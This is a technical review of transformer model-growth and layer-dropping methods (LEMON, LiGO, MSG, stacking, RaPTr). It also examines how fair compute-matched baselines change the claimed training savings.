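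### LEMON: exact copies with unequal shares

LEMON preserves the outputs without masks. Like *Net2Net*, it duplicates units, but it divides their outgoing weights unequally. If a unit with output h and outgoing weight v becomes two copies, their combined contribution is

αvh + βvh = vh, provided that α + β = 1

*Net2Net* and FPI set both α and β to one half. LEMON gives them unequal values, so the two copies receive different gradients and can learn different things.

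A fixed ratio such as one third to two thirds may do this only slowly, because Adam rescales gradients so that two differing only by a constant factor produce almost the same first update. LEMON's experiments split the weights randomly instead. In BERT, the new copy gets tiny random outgoing weights and the original keeps the remainder. In the image models, each copy gets about half, plus or minus a random amount.

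*SPARKLING* (2026) tested uneven splitting in a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward networks in a layer. Splitting with either fixed or random ratios gave a higher final loss than the paper's method, which warms up the learning rate again specifically for the new weights.

LEMON solves the normalisation problem by filling each new position with the vector's mean. This keeps the mean the same and shrinks the standard deviation by a known factor, √(512/768) ≈ 0.82 when the width grows from 512 to 768. Multiplying the learned scale by the same factor corrects for this. After normalisation, the new positions are exactly zero, so the weights that multiply them can have any value without affecting the outputs. To keep the new positions equal to the mean throughout the model, LEMON gives each sub-layer extra output weights that are averages of the existing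 ones.

A new layer goes directly above its source and starts as the identity. One way to achieve this is to include pairs of identical units whose outgoing weights have opposite signs, so that their outputs cancel. For BERT, Wang, Su and colleagues instead zeroed the last matrix of each sub-layer in the new layers, as in Gong and colleagues' 2019 controls. They filled the rest of each new layer with trained weights, whereas the controls used random ones. Following AKI, Wang, Su and colleagues also took the extra heads and feed-forward units from the next layer up.

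All of this works for pre-LN models. In post-LN models like the original BERT, the new width must be a whole multiple of the old one, so LEMON cannot grow them from 512 to 768. The BERT experiments all use the pre-LN variant.

LEMON is the only one of the three methods with a learning rate schedule designed for the grown model. Wang, Su and colleagues developed it on a Vision Transformer, a transformer that classifies images, which they grew from 6 layers of width 512 to 12 layers of width 768. They tried peak learning rates of 0.001 (the usual value), 0.0002 and 0.0001. Accuracy fell during warm-up at all three rates, and fell most at 0.001, but only the model trained at 0.001 recovered to the accuracy of a large model trained from random weights. The two lower rates gave a lower training loss but worse accuracy on new images.

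*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) similarly found that, after stacking a 0.1-billion-parameter language model, keeping the original learning rate gave a better result than continuing at a lower one.

Wang, Su and colleagues also found that the learning rate should fall faster than in training from random weights. After 130 passes through the images, the grown model matched a baseline trained for 300, a saving of 56.7%. For BERT-Base, the baseline trained for 220,000 steps, and the grown models' learning rates reached their minimum after 132,000 or 165,000, depending on the source model. These comparisons are closer to fair than bert2BERT's because the grown models' schedules were planned for the shorter training, but the baseline did not get a shorter schedule of its own.

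### LiGO: learning how to grow

Wang, Panda and colleagues train their growth operator instead of choosing a copying rule. In their Linear Growth Operator (LiGO), every weight of the large model is a weighted combination of the small model's weights. A general map of this kind would be far too large to train, so LiGO splits it into parts for width and depth. The depth part has one number for each pair of an old layer and a new one, which sets how much of the old layer goes into the new one. Stacking and placing copies beside their sources are special cases in which all these numbers are 0 or 1. LiGO trains the map for 100 steps on the pretraining data, without requiring it to preserve the small model's outputs. It then builds the large model and trains it as usual.

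LiGO saved 44.7% of the FLOPs of training BERT-Base by growing it from a 6-layer model of width 512. In the same experiments, progressive stacking saved 34.1% and bert2BERT 29.0%. Chen and colleagues' main result had the opposite order, with bert2BERT saving 45.2% and stacking 24.3%, but bert2BERT started from a 12-layer model in that experiment. When they started it from a 6-layer model the same size as LiGO's, it saved 23.9%, slightly less than stacking.

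LiGO can also be combined with progressive layer dropping, which raised the saving by another 4.7 percentage points. Wang, Panda and colleagues had to limit the dropping rate to 0.1 to keep the model's quality, so training skipped only about 5% of layer runs, which is close to the extra saving.

### What the savings include

The papers' savings depend on different baselines, and only MSG counts the cost of training the small model.

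| Method | Small model (layers × width) | Large model | Baseline | Claimed saving | Small model's cost included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bert2BERT | 12 × 512 | BERT-Base | 40 passes | 45.2% of FLOPs | No |
| bert2BERT | 6 × 512 | BERT-Base | 40 passes | 23.9% of FLOPs | No |
| bert2BERT | 12 × 512 | GPT, 12 × 768 | 20 passes | 47% of FLOPs | No |
| MSG | 3 × 512 | BERT-Base | 1,000,000 steps | 44% of time (1.8×) | Yes |
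| MSG | 6 × 768 | BERT-Large | 1,000,000 steps | 55% of time (2.2×) | Yes |
| MSG | 3 × 512 | GPT-2, 12 × 768 | 240,000 steps | 28% of time (1.4×) | Yes |
| LEMON | 6 × 384 | BERT-Base, pre-LN | 220,000 steps | 25.5% of compute | No |
| LEMON | 6 × 512 | BERT-Base, pre-LN | 220,000 steps | 33.2% of compute | No |
| LEMON | 6 × 512 | Vision Transformer, 12 × 768 | 300 passes | 56.7% of compute | No |
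| LiGO | 6 × 512 | BERT-Base | 400,000 steps | 44.7% of FLOPs | No |

It is reasonable to leave out the compute used to train the small model if that model already exists for another purpose, as when a company releases the same model in several sizes. But a comparison with stacking should include it, because stacking starts from scratch.

Counting the compute used to train the source model can greatly reduce the savings. bert2BERT's source, a 12-layer model of width 512, takes about 46% as much compute per step as BERT-Base. If it had trained for the same 40 passes, that compute would cancel the entire 45.2% saving. LEMON's two BERT sources take roughly 14% and 24% as much compute per step as the full model. If each had trained for 220,000 steps, both savings would shrink to about 10%.

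LiGO does better when the source model's training is counted. Its source trained for 220,000 steps, which would use about 13% of the baseline's compute and reduce the saving to just over 30%. Wang, Panda and colleagues also tried a source trained for only 50,000 steps, which saved 35.2%, or about 32% after subtracting the source's training. A briefly trained small model can therefore be almost as useful as a fully trained one, which is consistent with the short early stages used in stacking.

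### Does exact preservation speed up later learning?

The clearest evidence in favour comes from MSG, because Yao and colleagues trained the same models with and without masks. On the BERT-Large schedule above, the average GLUE score was 83.2 with masks and 82.2 without. On a faster schedule, with several growth steps within 100,000 training steps, the scores were 79.1 and 77.9, and training looked more stable with masks. Nearly two thirds of the gap on the first schedule comes from CoLA, the small grammar task, while the gap on the faster schedule is spread over more tasks.

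The benefit may come from introducing new parts gradually rather than from preserving the model's outputs exactly at the moment of growth. Yao and colleagues varied how long the masks took to rise, using a small sample of the data. After 10,000 steps, the training loss was 3.36 without masks, 3.34 when they rose over 100 steps, 3.25 over 250 steps and 3.23 over 500 or more. The 100-step version also preserves the outputs exactly when the model grows, but it lowered the loss by only 0.02.

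LEMON's results also support exact preservation, but less directly. On image classification, it beat both FPI and AKI, which did worse than ordinary training under the usual learning rate schedule. LEMON still did better when Wang, Su and colleagues trained the other methods with its faster schedule. But the methods also differ in how they break symmetry and where they put new layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preservation.

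However, AKI disrupts the model more than FPI and still saves more compute. This comparison also mixes two effects, because AKI breaks the symmetry and FPI does not. In MSG's experiments on BERT-Large, a model grown with random new weights and no masks scored 82.2. A version of bert2BERT's operator that uses the *Net2Net* rule for width and places copied layers beside their sources scored 82.1 on the same schedule. In LEMON's learning rate tests, the peak rate that disturbed the grown model most during warm-up also gave the best final accuracy, so keeping the model close to its starting function was not what mattered most.

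*Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) tested preservation more directly by mixing random weights into an operator that preserves outputs exactly. With 20% random weights, the language model did slightly better than with none, but larger amounts made it much worse. A small disruption may therefore help if it lets the new units learn something different, while a large one destroys what the small model had learned.

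The answer may also differ between width and depth. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), which grew mixture-of-experts models, found that adding width usually reduced accuracy less at the moment of growth than adding depth, so an operator that adds only width has less disruption to avoid. Even for width alone, *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) found that neither starting points that preserve the outputs nor ones that deliberately depart from them were generally better. The better choice depended on the training conditions, and a short trial of the kind Karp and colleagues proposed could favour different operators depending on its length.

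## 2023: the baseline gets the same budget

Most of the savings claimed for stacking and layer dropping came from comparing a run that used less compute with an ordinary run planned for a larger budget. In a NeurIPS 2023 paper, Kaddour and colleagues argued that this is unfair to ordinary training and retested the methods against it with equal GPU time. Stacking had an advantage at short budgets, but this shrank as the budget grew. Progressive layer dropping had a higher training loss than ordinary training throughout.

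### Reading the baseline too early

A model's quality at a given step depends on how long its run was planned to last. While the learning rate is high, the weights move quickly but jump around, because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. As the rate falls towards zero, the weights settle and the loss drops. A checkpoint from before that drop is usually worse than the final model of a run planned to end at the same step.

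Stretching the learning rate schedule can make ordinary training look slow. A run planned for 400,000 steps keeps its learning rate high for longer than one planned for 300,000, so it tends to reach a given loss later. Any speedup over ordinary training therefore depends partly on the schedule length the experimenter chose.

The 2019 stacking experiment shows the problem. Converted to steps of the full 12-layer model, the compute of Gong and colleagues' three stages is

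(3 × 50,000 + 6 × 70,000 + 12 × 280,000) / 12 = 327,500

By step 327,500, the 400,000-step baseline had used as much compute as the whole stacked run, but comparing their losses at that point could be unfair to the baseline. If its learning rate rose for 10,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero, as in the original BERT recipe, it would still be at 19% of its peak (72,500/390,000), while the stacked model's learning rate would have finished decaying.

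A fair comparison for stacking is a 12-layer model whose learning rate reaches its final value at step 327,500. This model would see 18% less text than the 400,000-step baseline and probably end with a slightly higher loss, but it should still do better than the baseline did at step 327,500. Stacking is the better use of compute only if it beats this shorter run. Gong and colleagues did not train one, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the 18% saving was real.

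### Steps, FLOPs or hours

A fair test also needs a unit for the budget. If the unit is training steps, a 3-layer step counts the same as a 12-layer step. Counting FLOPs corrects for this, but two programs with the same FLOP count can take very different amounts of time to run. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of recurrent networks, which process tokens one after another, and transformers, which process them in parallel.

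Raw training time has its own problems. It varies even on the same machine, with background processes and the clock speed of the chip, and researchers who share a cluster may get different hardware for each run. Kaddour and colleagues therefore propose reference system time (RST). They choose one machine and one set of software, measure the average time per step there over 1,000 steps, and multiply it by the number of steps in the run. The run itself can take place on any hardware. For a model that grows, each depth needs its own measurement:

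RST = (steps at the first depth × time per step at that depth) + (steps at the second depth × time per step at that depth) + …

Matching RST gives the baseline more steps than matching FLOPs does. Panigrahi and colleagues measured BERT-Base at 17.9 steps per second with 6 layers and 10.2 with 12, so a 6-layer step takes more than half as long as a 12-layer one. By layer count, a run of 100,000 steps at each depth would use as much compute as 150,000 full-depth steps. On their machine it would take 15,400 seconds, enough for 157,000 full-depth steps, so a baseline with the same RST would get 7,000 more steps than one matched by layer count.

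That ratio depends on the hardware, so another reference machine would give the baseline a different number of steps. RST makes results easier to reproduce, but they are still specific to one type of machine. FLOPs are easier to compare across studies, and Panigrahi and colleagues used them for their matched comparisons in 2024.

### Rules for a fair test

Kaddour and colleagues' experiments follow five rules:

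- Fix the budget in advance and give the same amount to every method.
- Set the learning rate by the share of the budget already spent, so that it reaches its final value just as the budget runs out.
- Tune the settings of every method.
- Compare final models, not checkpoints from the middle of a run.
- Repeat the runs with several random seeds.

The second rule matters especially for stacking because its early steps use less compute than later ones. In the 2019 run, the two shallow stages took 30% of the steps but only 14.5% of the compute. If the learning rate decayed linearly by steps, it would be down to about 72% of its peak when the model reached 12 layers. If it decayed by compute instead, it would still be at roughly 86%, and the newly copied layers would have more time to learn at a high rate.

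### The experiment

The BERT model had 16 layers and 120 million parameters. It trained on batches of 1,536 sequences of 128 tokens, with a peak learning rate of 0.001. The text came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and no run completed a full pass through it. Kaddour and colleagues took most of the settings from a recipe by Geiping and Goldstein for training a language model on one GPU in a day.

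They also trained T5-Base, a Google model in which one stack of layers processes the input text and another generates the output. T5 is pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text. After fine-tuning, they tested it on Super-Natural-Instructions (SNI), a collection of tasks described in plain language. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

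Each method had budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. The reference machine had a single GPU, an Nvidia RTX 3090 for BERT and the faster A100 for T5. The downstream scores are averages over three seeds.

For stacking, Kaddour and colleagues tried three pairs of doubling times within the 24-hour budget. Doubling after 3 and 7.2 hours worked about as well as making the first doubling slightly earlier, and doubling after 7.2 and 9.6 hours was slightly worse. They chose 3 and 7.2 hours, which are 12.5% and 30% of the run. Gong and colleagues had used the same percentages in 2019, but of steps instead of time. Switching to time gave the small models more of the budget, so the full-depth model got 70% of the time, compared with 85% of the compute in 2019. If step time were exactly proportional to depth, the stacked BERT would take 55% more steps than the baseline in the same 24 hours.

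For progressive layer dropping, Kaddour and colleagues varied how quickly dropping increases. Zhang and He had set this speed so that dropping practically reached its maximum after 5% of the run. Kaddour and colleagues kept that speed for BERT but chose one a fifth as large for T5, which stretches the increase over about 23% of the run. The choice made little difference. Dropping also made the T5 loss fluctuate, so they halved the learning rate for that model, which helped. They did not vary the maximum dropping rate or try schedules in which dropping decreases over time.

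The tuning was therefore not quite equal. Stacking and dropping each got a small search over their own settings, but mostly used a learning rate developed for ordinary training. Zhang and He's results had shown that the choice of learning rate can strongly affect such a comparison.

### Results for stacking and dropping

Stacking ended with the lowest training loss on both BERT and T5, but its lead had almost disappeared by 24 hours. Dropping had a higher loss than the baseline throughout, and it finished further behind the baseline than stacking finished ahead. If the plotted losses come directly from the training steps, they make dropping look somewhat worse than it is, because they were calculated with some layers missing.

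The table gives the scores after fine-tuning, with the standard deviation over the three seeds. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE.

| Test | Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (BERT) | Baseline | 77.1 ± 0.2 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 78.3 ± 1.1 |
| GLUE (BERT) | Stacking | 76.8 ± 0.8 | 78.4 ± 0.4 | 79.4 ± 0.2 |
| GLUE (BERT) | Dropping | 76.8 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.2 | 78.6 ± 0.1 |
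| SuperGLUE (BERT) | Baseline | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 58.5 ± 1.1 | 58.6 ± 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE (BERT) | Stacking | 58.6 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.7 | 58.7 ± 2.0 |
| SuperGLUE (BERT) | Dropping | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 58.5 ± 0.7 | 58.4 ± 0.8 |
| SNI (T5) | Baseline | 34.2 ± 0.2 | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 39.5 ± 0.1 |
| SNI (T5) | Stacking | 38.9 ± 0.2 | 39.2 ± 0.1 | 38.9 ± 0.2 |
| SNI (T5) | Dropping | 31.5 ± 0.3 | 34.4 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.5 |

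Stacking's clearest success was on T5 at the shortest budget. After 6 hours it scored 38.9, which was higher than the baseline's score after 12, so it reached that score in less than half the time the baseline needed. It then stopped improving, while the baseline kept improving and was 0.6 points ahead at 24 hours.

Kaddour and colleagues conclude that no method improved downstream performance at 24 hours. The GLUE scores make this less certain, since stacking scored 1.1 points higher than the baseline. With three seeds and a baseline standard deviation of 1.1, the usual 95% confidence interval for stacking's gain runs from about −1.5 to 3.7 points. The scores are therefore compatible with no gain, but also with a gain larger than the 2.5 points between the original BERT-Base and BERT-Large.

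A second set of baseline runs makes a gain from stacking more likely. To compare optimisers, Kaddour and colleagues also trained the BERT baseline in another 16-bit number format, and it scored 77.9 ± 0.3 on GLUE after 24 hours. They describe the baseline's training curves in the two formats as essentially identical. Stacking beats these runs by 1.5 points, which is several times the spread between seeds in either group.

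Even so, the gain may be narrow. Scores on MNLI, SST-2, QNLI and two other GLUE tasks hardly differed between methods. The largest gains were on CoLA, the small grammar task that also accounted for much of stacking's lead in 2019. On SuperGLUE, stacking matched the baseline at 24 hours, and on T5 it did worse. The results suggest that stacking gave no consistent gain across models and tests, but they are too noisy to rule out a gain for BERT.

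Fine-tuned scores are also insensitive to savings in compute. Increasing the baseline's budget from 6 hours to 24 raised its SuperGLUE score by only 0.8 points, less than the standard deviation over seeds, so SuperGLUE scores could not be used to detect a method that saves a quarter of the compute. On GLUE, halving the baseline's budget from 24 hours to 12 lowered its score by only half a point.

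### Would longer runs or more GPUs change the result?

Kaddour and colleagues' 24-hour baselines scored 1.5 to 2.6 points below the original models. By their figures, the original BERT-Base scores 80.9 on GLUE after fine-tuning, and the original T5 scores 41.0 on SNI. They acknowledge that their findings may not hold for much longer runs, but argue that a method for saving compute should work especially well when the budget is small.

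Their results suggest that longer runs would not help stacking at these model sizes. Stacking's lead in training loss shrank as the budget grew, just as Shen and colleagues' savings from growing GPT-2 had shrunk with longer training. Starting from a small model helps less when the large model has plenty of time to learn. The trend may be different if the final model's size increases with the budget.

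The single-GPU results also don't show how much time either method would save on a large cluster. With many GPUs, stacking's shallow early stage would save communication as well as arithmetic. Layer dropping could lose most of its time saving if each GPU skipped different layers.

### Why layer dropping had looked better

Zhang and He trained on the same text 186 times, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' main runs never repeated a text. A model that sees the same examples many times can overfit, meaning it keeps improving on those examples while getting worse on new ones. Kaddour and colleagues suspected that layer dropping had helped in 2020 by reducing overfitting, so they cut their dataset until a run went through it about 180 times. The baseline's validation loss eventually began to rise, and layer dropping prevented the rise.

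This shows that dropping layers can help by preventing overfitting, but not that it did so in Zhang and He's 2020 run. A run on one GPU processes far less text than theirs did on 64, so it can repeat its data 180 times only if the dataset is much smaller and therefore easier to memorise.

The schedule also matters. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, tested layer dropping on language models trained on each text only once. They tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) on a small model at several dropping rates, then transferred the settings to larger models. The table shows validation losses for a model with 906 million parameters, for which the baseline's loss was 1.953. The dropping rate always increased from the bottom layer to the top.

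| Dropping over time | 5% of FLOPs saved | 10% saved | 20% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.961 | 1.972 | 1.998 |
| Rising from zero | 1.979 | 2.014 | 2.090 |
| Falling to zero | 1.951 | 1.955 | 1.983 |

Elhoushi and colleagues contrast the poor results of the rising schedule with Zhang and He's success. But their version rises linearly over the whole run, while Zhang and He's is practically constant after the first 5%. The constant schedule is therefore the closer match, and it too was worse than the baseline at every level of saving. This agrees with the higher training loss that Kaddour and colleagues saw. A schedule in which dropping falls to zero did much better, and at a 5% saving in compute it matched the baseline. At 10% and 20% its loss was higher, so only those results need a comparison with a shorter baseline run.

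The same question arises for their larger models. With 1.8 billion parameters, falling dropout saved 15% of the FLOPs and lowered the loss from 1.849 to 1.836, a clear gain. With 3.9 billion, it saved 20% but raised the loss from 1.732 to 1.745. Elhoushi and colleagues plot loss against FLOPs and report that dropping is ahead at equal FLOPs for most of the run. But at equal FLOPs the run with dropping has taken more steps, so under a schedule set by steps its learning rate has fallen further. When the 3.9-billion-parameter run with dropping finishes, the baseline at the same compute is only 80% of the way through its run, so comparing the two there repeats the mistake of reading the 2019 baseline at step 327,500.

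### Similar rules in later benchmarks

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, applied similar rules to eleven optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates. They adjusted each optimiser's settings one at a time until no change gave a meaningful improvement, and compared models only at the end of training. Many of the newer optimisers had been claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In these tests, the best was 1.4 times as fast on small models and about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

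The tests also showed how misleading a weak baseline can be. Raising the learning rate in a widely used GPT-3 recipe made AdamW, the baseline, up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. The loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell, so the optimiser with the lowest loss mid-run did not always finish with the lowest loss.

Wen and colleagues trained AdamW on several amounts of data, with a separate full run for each, and fitted a curve of final loss against data. To calculate a rival optimizer's speedup, they used the curve to find how much data AdamW would need to match its final loss, then divided that amount by the data the rival used. For stacking, the same calculation with compute in place of data would give a saving that does not depend on the length of a single baseline run.

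Training a separate baseline for every budget takes a lot of compute, but a different learning rate schedule can reduce it. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a large language model that grew during training, keeps the rate constant for most of the run. At several points it branches off a short run in which the rate decays over 10% of the total steps. One long run can then supply fully decayed models for many budgets.

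The report's comparison of stacking with ordinary training used this method and included the compute from before growth. With C for compute, the fitted losses were 2.426 × C^−0.0597 for ordinary training and 2.394 × C^−0.0597 for stacking. Stacking therefore reaches the same loss with 20% less compute, since (2.394/2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.80. Both curves have the same exponent by assumption, so the fit cannot show whether the saving changes with scale.

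*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a study of training on two languages, avoids the problem by never lowering the learning rate. This makes checkpoints within a run comparable, but their losses are higher than they would be after a decay. Comparing stacking with ordinary training this way would be risky, because the method with the lower loss before a decay may have the higher loss after it.

The benefit of learning rate decay is less clear after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models of 1 and 8 billion parameters whose learning rate fell to zero, fell to a tenth of its peak, or did not fall. The models trained without decay performed better after further training on examples of good answers. If this also holds for BERT, a baseline trained without decay would be at less of a disadvantage on GLUE than in pretraining loss.

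Some newer tests also vary the baseline's size. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies a first phase of training on artificial data. It counts that phase against a fixed compute budget, gives the baseline the whole budget for ordinary text, and looks for the best model size at each budget. Kaddour and colleagues fixed the size of the final model, so they did not test whether a smaller model with ordinary training would be the best use of a short budget.

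Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, likewise fitted the best model size, amount of data and training settings separately for growing and ordinary transformers. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the growing model needed 35% less compute to reach the same loss, a factor of 1.55. An extra normalisation step, which also adds back the output of an early block of layers, gave a factor of 1.25 on its own. That leaves a factor of about 1.24, or a saving of 19%, for the rest of the method. The total advantage increased with compute, whereas the lead in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment shrank, but in this study larger budgets also meant larger models.

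## 2024: random subnetworks that grow during training

Progressive layer dropping (PLD) keeps skipping layers until pretraining ends. Panigrahi and colleagues kept the random skipping but reversed the schedule. Their method, Random Part Training (RaPTr), skips many layers at first, fewer in each later stage and none in the last. They argue that PLD did poorly because of when it skipped layers, and that layer dropping can compete with stacking if the model finishes training at full depth.

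### The algorithm

RaPTr divides training into stages, as gradual stacking does. Each stage has a set I of layers that always run and a keep probability p for the other layers. A training step works as follows:

1. For each layer outside I, the program draws a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise.
2. The batch passes through the layers in I and the layers that drew a 1. Residual connections carry the vectors past the rest.
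3. The program computes the loss, runs the backward pass through the same layers and updates the weights.

From one stage to the next, p can rise but not fall, and I can gain layers but not lose them. If the model has L layers and I contains |I| of them, the expected cost of a step relative to a full-depth step is

(|I| + (L − |I|)p) / L

For BERT-Base, the stage schedule 6-8-10-12 now gives the average depth in each stage. The first and last layers always run, so |I| = 2 and the average depth is 2 + 10p.

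| Stage | Keep probability of layers 2 to 11 | Average depth | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 8 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10 | 83% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 12 | 100% |

With stages of equal length, the run uses 75% of the baseline's compute. For other depths L, Panigrahi and colleagues recommend starting with L/2 layers and adding L/6 at each transition, which reduces compute by the same amount.

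Unlike stacking, RaPTr has all the model's weights from the start, so researchers can test the full model at any time. They can also begin with some full-depth training. Panigrahi and colleagues did this for the first 30,000 of 400,000 steps on a larger language model, UL2, because a large model's loss falls quickly at first. However, RaPTr needs memory for the full set of weights and Adam's running averages throughout the run, whereas a stacked model needs that much only in its last stage.

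The method can also skip parts of layers. In one variant, each layer runs a random subset of its attention heads. In another, the program splits each feed-forward sub-layer into four parts and runs some of them.

### Which layers always run, and how to rescale them

Panigrahi and colleagues chose the first and last layers for I after trying eight sets on BERT-Base, in runs of 100,000 steps. The loss was 2.11 with those two fixed and 2.12 with none fixed, a difference too small to mean much in single runs. Fixing five layers was clearly worse, with losses of 2.16 and 2.18. The cost formula suggests this is because, with five layers always on and an average of six, each of the other seven can run on only one step in seven.

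Skipping layers also shortens the running sum that later layers receive in a pre-LN model. PLD's rescaling preserves each layer's average contribution, whereas RaPTr's is meant to preserve the length of the summed vector. At initialization, each layer adds about the same amount to the squared length, so when a layer is followed by two skipped ones, RaPTr multiplies its contribution by √3 to account for all three. This made the full model's validation loss easier to follow in the early stages but had little effect on the final result.

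In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi and colleagues found a more practical reason to rescale. Dividing by the keep probability, as PLD does, kept vector sizes stable across dropping rates, so the best learning rate, batch size and weight decay stayed about the same for most rates. Without rescaling, each rate would have needed its own tuning.

### The polynomial experiment

Panigrahi and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem whose difficulty they could control, to show what late dropping might harm. Each input was a list of 100 numbers, each randomly 1 or −1. The target was a randomly weighted sum of products of these numbers, such as x₃x₈x₁₁. The sum included 20 products of each degree (the number of variables multiplied together) from 1 to 10. High-degree products are hard to learn because flipping any one variable reverses the product's sign, so knowing all but one variable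 gives no information about the product.

The network had 20 residual layers, each a small feed-forward network. The researchers compared ordinary training with RaPTr and PLD, both of which used 20% fewer FLOPs. (The paper's appendix gives the figure as "80% lower", which should read 20% lower. RaPTr's stages averaged 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers, so even its first stage saved only 60%.)

They then measured how well each network had learned each degree. Multiplying the network's output by one product and averaging over random inputs gives the network's coefficient for that product, because the contributions of the other products average to zero. The error for a degree is the sum of squared errors in its coefficients divided by the sum of the squared true coefficients. It is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 if the network's coefficients for that degree are all zero.

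RaPTr ended with about the same loss as ordinary training. It learned the low-degree terms quickly and the high-degree ones in later stages. PLD finished with a much higher loss and large errors on the high-degree terms. Panigrahi and colleagues attribute this to PLD's reduced capacity late in training, when the network should be learning the most complex terms.

The PLD network used all 20 layers at test time, so the explanation has to involve training. According to the PLD formula, once the drop rate levels off at the setting used, all 20 layers run together on only about 1% of steps. The network has to learn a function that stays accurate with about four layers missing, which may rule out computations that need many layers to work together.

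But the experiment changes two things at once, because RaPTr both reduces dropping over time and ends with a period of full-depth training. A run with constant dropping followed by full-depth training would show whether the gradual growth matters or only the full-depth finish. The methods also skip different layers. PLD skips the upper layers most, while RaPTr treated all layers alike in this experiment.

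### The two-layer theorem

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that RaPTr learns simple terms before complex ones in a network with two layers. The target is

√3/2 + (√3/2)x₁ − x₁x₂

and the network computes

y₁ = p₀ + sin(w₁·x + b₁), then y₂ = y₁ + sin(w₂·x + y₁ + b₂)

where p₀, b₁ and b₂ are adjustable numbers, and w₁ and w₂ are lists of weights. All of them start at zero. Training has three parts:

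- At first only p₀ trains, and it reaches √3/2, the constant term.
- Each step then trains one randomly chosen layer without the other. Both layers learn (√3/2)x₁. They do this by setting the weight on x₁ to π/3, since sin(±π/3) = ±√3/2.
- Finally, both layers run but only the second trains. The first already supplies the x₁ term, so the second changes to −x₁x₂.

At the end, the second layer computes sin(πx₁/2 + πx₂/2 + π/2). This equals −1 when x₁ and x₂ are the same and 1 when they differ, which is −x₁x₂. With a small learning rate η, each part takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and the final error is at most proportional to η.

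A single layer cannot fit the target. The absolute values of its coefficients on x₁ and x₁x₂ sum to at most 1 for any weights, while those of the target sum to √3/2 + 1, or about 1.87. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that moving towards smaller subnetworks, as PLD does, reduces what the network can express.

This part of the argument is weaker than the result about RaPTr. PLD doesn't shrink the network to one layer. With two layers and its usual limit of 0.5, the lower layer would run on 75% of steps and the upper on 50%, so both would run on 37.5%. The theorem doesn't cover training under those conditions. It also gives no reason to prefer RaPTr to stacking, which Panigrahi and colleagues say would learn the terms in the same order.

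### Does the argument apply to language?

The polynomial experiment and the theorem both predict that PLD should do worse than RaPTr, and in Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments on BERT and UL2, PLD had a higher loss at equal FLOPs. Text has no obvious counterpart to a polynomial's degree, and neither result predicts how much worse PLD should be on a language model.

In Elhoushi and colleagues' tests on models that predict the next word, a falling drop rate did best and a rising one worst at 271 and 503 million parameters, as with the 906-million-parameter model. With 503 million parameters and a 10% saving, for example, the loss was 2.116 for a falling rate, 2.132 for a constant rate and 2.172 for a rising rate, compared with 2.110 for ordinary training.

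Those results favour the schedule but don't establish why it works. Panigrahi and colleagues describe it as moving from simple functions to complex ones. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that it moves from a hard task to an easier one, because predicting text with few layers is difficult. They also suggest that random skipping lets training explore a wider range of weights early on, and that the falling skip rate then lets the weights settle.

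*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives some evidence against the exploration idea. It tested ordinary dropout, which drops units rather than layers, on BERT-Base and on next-word models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The best models were trained without dropout, even early in training. If early noise were helpful in itself, early dropout should have improved the models. However, skipping a layer is a different kind of noise, and unlike ordinary dropout it saves compute.

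### Why the loss stays smooth when layers return

The loss of a stacked model often jumps when the model grows. RaPTr also changes suddenly between stages, but Panigrahi and colleagues found that BERT's loss kept falling smoothly when trained this way. To explain this, they analysed the simplest transition, from training with one random layer missing to training with all layers.

Let Ψ_ℓ be the distance that the final vector moves when layer ℓ is missing, and ‖F‖ the length of the final vector. The difference between the full model's loss and the average loss with one layer missing is at most

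μ × average of (Ψ_ℓ / ‖F‖)

where the average is over layers and inputs, and the constant μ limits how strongly the loss responds to a relative change in the vector. Relative change is the right measure because a transformer normalises the final vector before making its prediction, so lengthening the whole vector has no effect.

This bound leads to the earlier result that the loss gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√L in random linear networks with both residual connections and normalisation. Later layers enlarge the whole sum, including the part that layer ℓ added, so Ψ_ℓ grows to about √(L/ℓ). The average of Ψ_ℓ over all layers stays roughly constant as L increases, while ‖F‖ grows like √L.

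Without normalisation, removing a layer changes the output by about 70% of its length at any depth, and without residual connections the output becomes an almost unrelated vector. The benefit of residual connections depends partly on the layers being random. If all layers are identical, the change shrinks with depth even without residual connections, because repeating the same operation turns the vector towards a fixed direction.

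The measurements on BERT-Large were more favourable than the random case. Panigrahi and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps with one of its 24 layers missing each time. The vector's length grew in proportion to ℓ, faster than √ℓ, and Ψ_ℓ hardly depended on which layer was missing. By their fitted curve, removing the bottom layer moved the final vector only about 1.5 times as far as removing the top one. They infer from comparing layers within this one model that the loss gap should shrink at least as fast as L^−0.88, but they did not test this on models of different depths.

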